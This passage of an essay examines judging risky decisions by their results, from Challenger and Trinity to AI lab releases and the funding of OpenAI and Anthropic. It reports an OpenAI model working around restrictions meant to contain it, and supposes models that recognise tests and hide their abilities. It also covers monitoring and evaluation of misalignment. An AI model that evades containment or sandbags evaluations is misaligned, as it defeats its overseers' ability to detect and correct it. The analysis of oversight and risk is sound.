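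The most closely studied case is the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until they treated damage that the design had never allowed for as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

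The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to treating successful flights as evidence of safety. RoSPA's *Accident and incident investigation lessons from rocket science* quotes him comparing this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly unfair to NASA, which did not know its odds and could learn a little about them from each flight. A player who already knows that one chamber in six is loaded learns nothing from surviving.

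NASA could not learn much from the safe flights, though. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and 24 successes are compatible with a 12% risk of losing the shuttle on each flight. Over its whole history the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 70%. The damaged seals were much better evidence of the risk than the number of safe landings.

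Near misses allow a better estimate of the risk of disaster because they are more common than disasters. If five of 20 releases had a serious fault, and one such fault in ten leads to disaster, the risk is about 2.5% per release, even though the record contains no disasters. An outsider who counts only disasters will miss this risk, and AI companies largely decide which faults outsiders hear about.

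### Trinity, and catastrophes that leave no observers

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Häggström stresses that those in charge did not know that. He compares the test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research. The Manhattan Project physicists had likewise ended their report on ignition, which they considered very unlikely, by calling further work "highly desirable".

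The parallel between the Trinity test and GPT-4's release is a little weak. The report that Häggström quotes dates from 1946, after the test, so it is imperfect evidence of what the physicists thought beforehand. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the US government proceeded after receiving assurances that the chance of ignition was vanishingly small. Those assurances came from calculations about a specific physical process, and no one can yet calculate an AI model's behavior in the same way. If the Trinity test was a sound decision, it was because the calculations were good enough for the stakes. The atmosphere's survival does not help justify that decision, just as GPT-4's harmless release does not help justify OpenAI's "probably".

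If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would be alive to discuss the decision. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this distorts the historical record. Survivors will find no extinction in their past however dangerous it was, so a history without extinction can't show that the danger was low. For AI, the argument applies only to catastrophes that kill everyone. A disaster that killed a million people would leave witnesses, so its absence is ordinary evidence about how likely it was.

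The main objection is that survival is something we observe. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and lives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that the historical record is not biased in the way Ćirković and colleagues suppose. If the objection is right, survival is evidence of safety, but no stronger than any other clean record, so the 14% limit still applies.

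### Why the results were good

A lab's harmless releases might reflect good safeguards, models too weak to do great damage, or luck. The explanation matters for the next release, because safeguards may carry over to a stronger model but weakness by definition will not. Häggström thinks weakness is the likelier explanation. AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Häggström grants that this seems to have worked so far, but mostly because no model has been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests. A more capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

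In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

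METR's finding supports Anthropic's conclusion about July 2026, but it undermines the most natural reason for extending that conclusion to 2027. METR examined why the risk was low instead of inferring it from the lack of disasters, so its finding provides evidence that a clean record can't.

A lab can also learn from small failures before a large one happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work unaided for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions its users had not wanted, including working around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these actions. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it. It then restored limited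 access.

OpenAI treated the failures as a warning even though no serious harm had occurred, which is close to the opposite of what NASA did with the damaged seals. The company sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it is fair evidence for releasing a model to a few closely watched users first. It is weaker evidence for the tests that OpenAI's earlier models had passed, because the same kind of testing did not detect this model's faults. Luck may also have helped, since the model got past at least one barrier and the damage was small partly because of what it happened to be trying to do.

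OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had begun restoring access. The replay is better evidence because it tested the safeguards against known failures, while the lack of serious incidents since then might only mean that the model had not encountered similar situations.

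## Judging those who backed and built AI labs

People also judge the funders and founders of AI labs by how the labs turned out. These results take years to appear and depend on many later decisions by other people, so they are harder to trace to the original choice than the result of a single release. The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns a 2017 grant to OpenAI.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

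Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, published its reasons for recommending the grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit a little over a year old (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from having a say in how OpenAI approached safety.

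Open Philanthropy openly treated the grant as a long shot, and was willing to spend a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, it was fairly likely that OpenAI would matter far more than organisations working only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers discount the judgment, but Open Philanthropy was still relying on advice from people who worked for the recipient.

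Open Philanthropy also wrote down how it would judge the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. A fuller review after three years would consider whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to do so. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published any such review. That is a loss, because the review would have been done before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, using questions chosen in advance. Open Philanthropy made no further grants to OpenAI, but this doesn't amount to admitting that the first one failed, since OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere.

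Some people objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017, when nobody knew how OpenAI would turn out. Observers had called the board seat cheap, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. The blogger Ben Hoffman replied that if the money wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Informed opinion was divided, however. One commenter who was critical of OpenAI's whole technical approach still thought the grant was a good idea, while agreeing that the published explanation reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy.

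A reader could have noticed at the time that this explanation omits the possible downsides of an endorsement and the possibility that the grant might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that its full thinking would be too difficult to communicate, so it may have considered both in private.

### Verdicts that followed the news

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic, a rival lab. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

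Opinions of the 2017 grant rose and fell with these events, although nothing about the decision to make it had changed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to alignment research, and one online commenter declared that the grant had already proved worthwhile. On the day after Altman's dismissal, a defender still considered the grant a good bet, while another commenter feared it was a major blunder but saw some chance that it would prove one of the best decisions ever made. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team behind the July promise.

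That year Stephen Fowler, writing on a forum for people who worry about AI risk, called for everyone involved in recommending the grant to be excluded from AI safety decisions. Fowler argued that people have nothing at stake if they face no consequences for terrible decisions. Fowler also wrote that OpenAI was clearly not giving safety enough priority over making its models more capable, and that this had been the default outcome because people seldom turn down huge profits and power.

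The first of these claims is about a result, but the argument depends on the second, which is about what anyone could have foreseen in 2017. When a critic pointed this out, Fowler agreed that the claim was that the grant had been obviously bad ex ante. Only some of Fowler's evidence was available in 2017. It was known then that the grant gave money to a group trying to build AGI, but Fowler also argued that the grant had little effect on OpenAI's governance, citing the board's later failure to remove Altman.

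The same critic answered that people betting on the outcome in November 2023 had thought Altman might well not return. If he hadn't, anyone who favoured his dismissal would probably be calling the grant a governance success. Fowler conceded a little, but replied that Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the average gambler. This is true, but no amount of inside knowledge in 2017 would have let it predict how a five-day struggle would end six years later. It could, however, have estimated how much power one or two directors would have over a company whose staff and investors disagreed with them.

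Even if Altman's dismissal had lasted, the grant might not have been a success, since some of its defenders feared he would start a less careful lab. Others thought buying the seat was reasonable and the mistake was failing to protect it later. On that view, critics are blaming the 2017 decision for errors made in 2021 or 2023.

In January 2023, before the board crisis, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky disagreed that it had done more harm than good. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose had been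 to gain a role in early decisions. Karnofsky was not a neutral judge of his own grant, and he gave no example of a decision that his presence had changed. Board meetings are private, so outsiders cannot check how much he influenced decisions, which was the most important benefit.

### Did the money matter?

OpenAI already existed before the grant, though some critics write as if the grant created it. One commenter, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. The commenter thought the most likely difference was that, without the grant, OpenAI would have sought new money and set up its for-profit company before 2019.

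But a grant can speed up a lab that would have existed anyway. A sceptic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. A lab with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises that to 73%. For a lab with $1 billion, success is nearly certain with or without the extra money.

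OpenAI's position in 2017 was somewhere between these. The grant looks trivial beside the up to $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised, but its yearly payment of $10 million could have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's costs that year. Fowler cited a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million.

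The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant guessed that safety-minded people working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and thought the speed-up from the money was tiny by comparison. The grant didn't bring most of those people to OpenAI, but if it encouraged even a few of them, the harm Hoffman identified was larger than the harm from the money.

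### How little one failed bet shows

Karnofsky described his job to Patel as finding ten things to do and having nine of them "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth would make up for the rest. For a funder like this, a good decision usually ends in failure. If ten independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so more than a third of funders who followed this policy perfectly would have no successes.

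A single failure is therefore weak evidence about a funder's judgment. Suppose that a good funder's long shots succeed 10% of the time and a poor funder's 2%, and that an observer thinks a particular funder is equally likely to be good or poor. One failure lowers the observer's belief that the funder is good from 50% to 48%. Ten failures in a row lower it to 30%, which is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that the funder is poor. If the first long shot succeeds instead, the observer's belief rises from 50% to 83%, though a poor funder will sometimes get lucky too.

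Punishing people for failed bets also changes which bets they make. In reply to Fowler, several commenters argued that leaders who expect to lose their positions after a bad result will avoid worthwhile risks. One of them added that declining to act is also a bet, but its failures usually go unnoticed, and nobody demands a resignation over a grant that was never made. A funder can then most safely look like a good decision-maker by making a few cautious grants and passing over the most valuable opportunities. This commenter thought Open Philanthropy's actual fault in recent years was making too few bold bets.

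The defence has a limit, which the same commenter acknowledged. It excuses a funder who wasted money, but not one who paid for something that was foreseeably harmful. Take three grants that each cost 1 unit:

| Grant | If it succeeds | If it fails | Chance of failure | Expected value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Benefit of 1.5 | – | 0% | +0.5 |
| Long shot that can only waste money | Benefit of 30 | No effect | 90% | +2.0 |
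| Long shot that can do damage | Benefit of 30 | Harm of 3 | 90% | −0.7 |

If a judge punishes every failure, funders are pushed towards the safe grant, even though the harmless long shot is worth four times as much. But excusing every failed long shot would also excuse the third grant, which was a mistake from the start. Because the two long shots fail equally often, the judge can't tell them apart by their success rates and has to ask what was likely to happen if each one failed.

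The OpenAI grant risked more than wasted money, because it could lend a good name to a company that then raced ahead. Fowler needed to establish how probable and how bad that outcome looked in 2017, and mostly didn't. That would be a fair question by Karnofsky's own standard. He told Patel that no philanthropist can avoid unintended effects, but that it would be irresponsible to enter a field on a mistaken theory when "a little bit more homework" would have exposed the mistake.

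Another participant in the 2024 dispute proposed judging leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed. Someone who said "this is a tough call" and turned out to be wrong could stay, but someone who had made opponents look stupid, or used influence to keep them quiet, should go. Observers can apply this test before the result is known, but it would miss a leader who listens politely and reasons badly. Dissent can also be absent even if nobody suppresses it. One commenter recalled staying silent as a newcomer, assuming that more senior people had good reasons they weren't sharing.

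### A pattern of opposite results

A long series of bad results is harder to attribute to luck than a single one. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe spent a decade making it more powerful. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and he thinks nobody can reliably calculate whether it has. But he claims that people with this tendency can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

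Ngo's examples come from three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the push to build larger language models, arguing in part that safety research needed them. Researchers concerned with safety developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which Ngo thinks helped make ChatGPT usable. WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, attracted safety researchers because it might be more honest, and it later became ChatGPT's direct predecessor. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment, but Ngo points out that the company had to build the assistant first.

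There are fewer independent failures here than there appear to be, because the same small group of people, sharing the same ideas, worked on one technology that turned out to be extraordinarily productive. Commenters on Ngo's series also offered an innocent explanation, that it was much easier to make AI more capable than to make it safe. If so, even people with excellent judgment might have advanced capabilities more than safety, and it is unclear whether a better route existed. Others asked how Ngo was assessing the counterfactual, since nobody knows what the balance between capabilities and safety would be if there had been no alignment research.

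How much the pattern should count depends on that explanation. If people with poor judgment would produce it 80% of the time and people with good judgment only 10%, seeing it should cut an observer's confidence that they have good judgment from 50% to 11%. If people with good judgment would produce it 60% of the time, because capabilities were so much easier, that confidence should fall only to 43%. Ngo's argument needs something like the first set of numbers, and the history of the three companies doesn't establish them.

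Some of Ngo's other evidence doesn't depend on how AI turns out. He remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would be safer because it would prevent an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could later cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might instead have changed his mind. Either way, the contradiction between his argument and his plan is evidence about his reasoning. Ngo also criticises himself for once voting down a forum post critical of AI companies, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

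A reply beneath Ngo's essay describes the opposite case, people who held back. In early 2023 the writer's research group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, but published nothing about these ideas and went on with other work. The group later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The writer complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Anyone who judges researchers and funders by visible results will overlook this group and the grants that funders declined.

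### Would the world be better without Anthropic?

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, were early investors. Critics now blame the two investors for financing another competitor in a dangerous race, while admirers credit them with giving the world a safer leading lab than it would otherwise have.

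Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the critics' case in April 2026. When asked what effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time) had done wrong on AI, he began with their role as early funders and a source of staff for two of the leading companies. He usually gives less weight to such blame because somebody else might have done the same thing, but he reduced it less here because effective altruists had an unusual combination of views that their replacements would probably have lacked. His overall verdict was milder than the exchange that followed might suggest, as he had put the chance that the movement's effect on AI risk was positive at about 55%.

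The blogger Scott Alexander replied that if people like Bensinger had had their way, Anthropic would not exist and no safety-minded people would have joined the labs. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them would have a serious alignment team. The world would have gained perhaps two years, but Alexander considered them worthless because governments and the public would have woken up to the danger that much later.

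Nobody has observed the world that Alexander describes, and each part of it is open to challenge. Two more years might have been valuable to researchers working on theory, who need time more than powerful models to study. Alexander also counted among the benefits of the present world a company that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had set up to build safe superintelligence, but another participant objected that it had never published anything about how it would advance alignment. Like the critics, who list results they dislike, Alexander lists results he likes. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster next year, many people who now admire the investors of 2021 would think them reckless, even though the investors' decision would be the same.

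Tallinn has been less certain than either side. He wrote that he hesitated before investing in Anthropic because he would be signalling approval, and that Wei Dai, another potential investor, declined largely for that reason. Tallinn doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined too, though he allows that the difference may not be visible yet. He argued that Anthropic would have raised the same amount elsewhere, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. His investments also pay for his donations, which are most needed if AI advances quickly.

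If Tallinn is right that other investors would have stepped in, his money did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to bring about Anthropic's safety research, which they would have funded too. An investor who uses this argument to avoid blame can't also take credit for the research. Tallinn can still take credit for the good done by his donations, and perhaps for some influence on the company's direction, since he believed the founders wanted to keep ordinary venture capital's profit motive out of their early strategy.

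The investors' decision would be easier to judge if Anthropic had published its intentions in 2021. Some early supporters believed it had a policy of not pushing AI's capabilities forward, but some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had stated such an intention publicly, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company changed course. They could also have held him to it without first agreeing on whether the world was better off with Anthropic in it.
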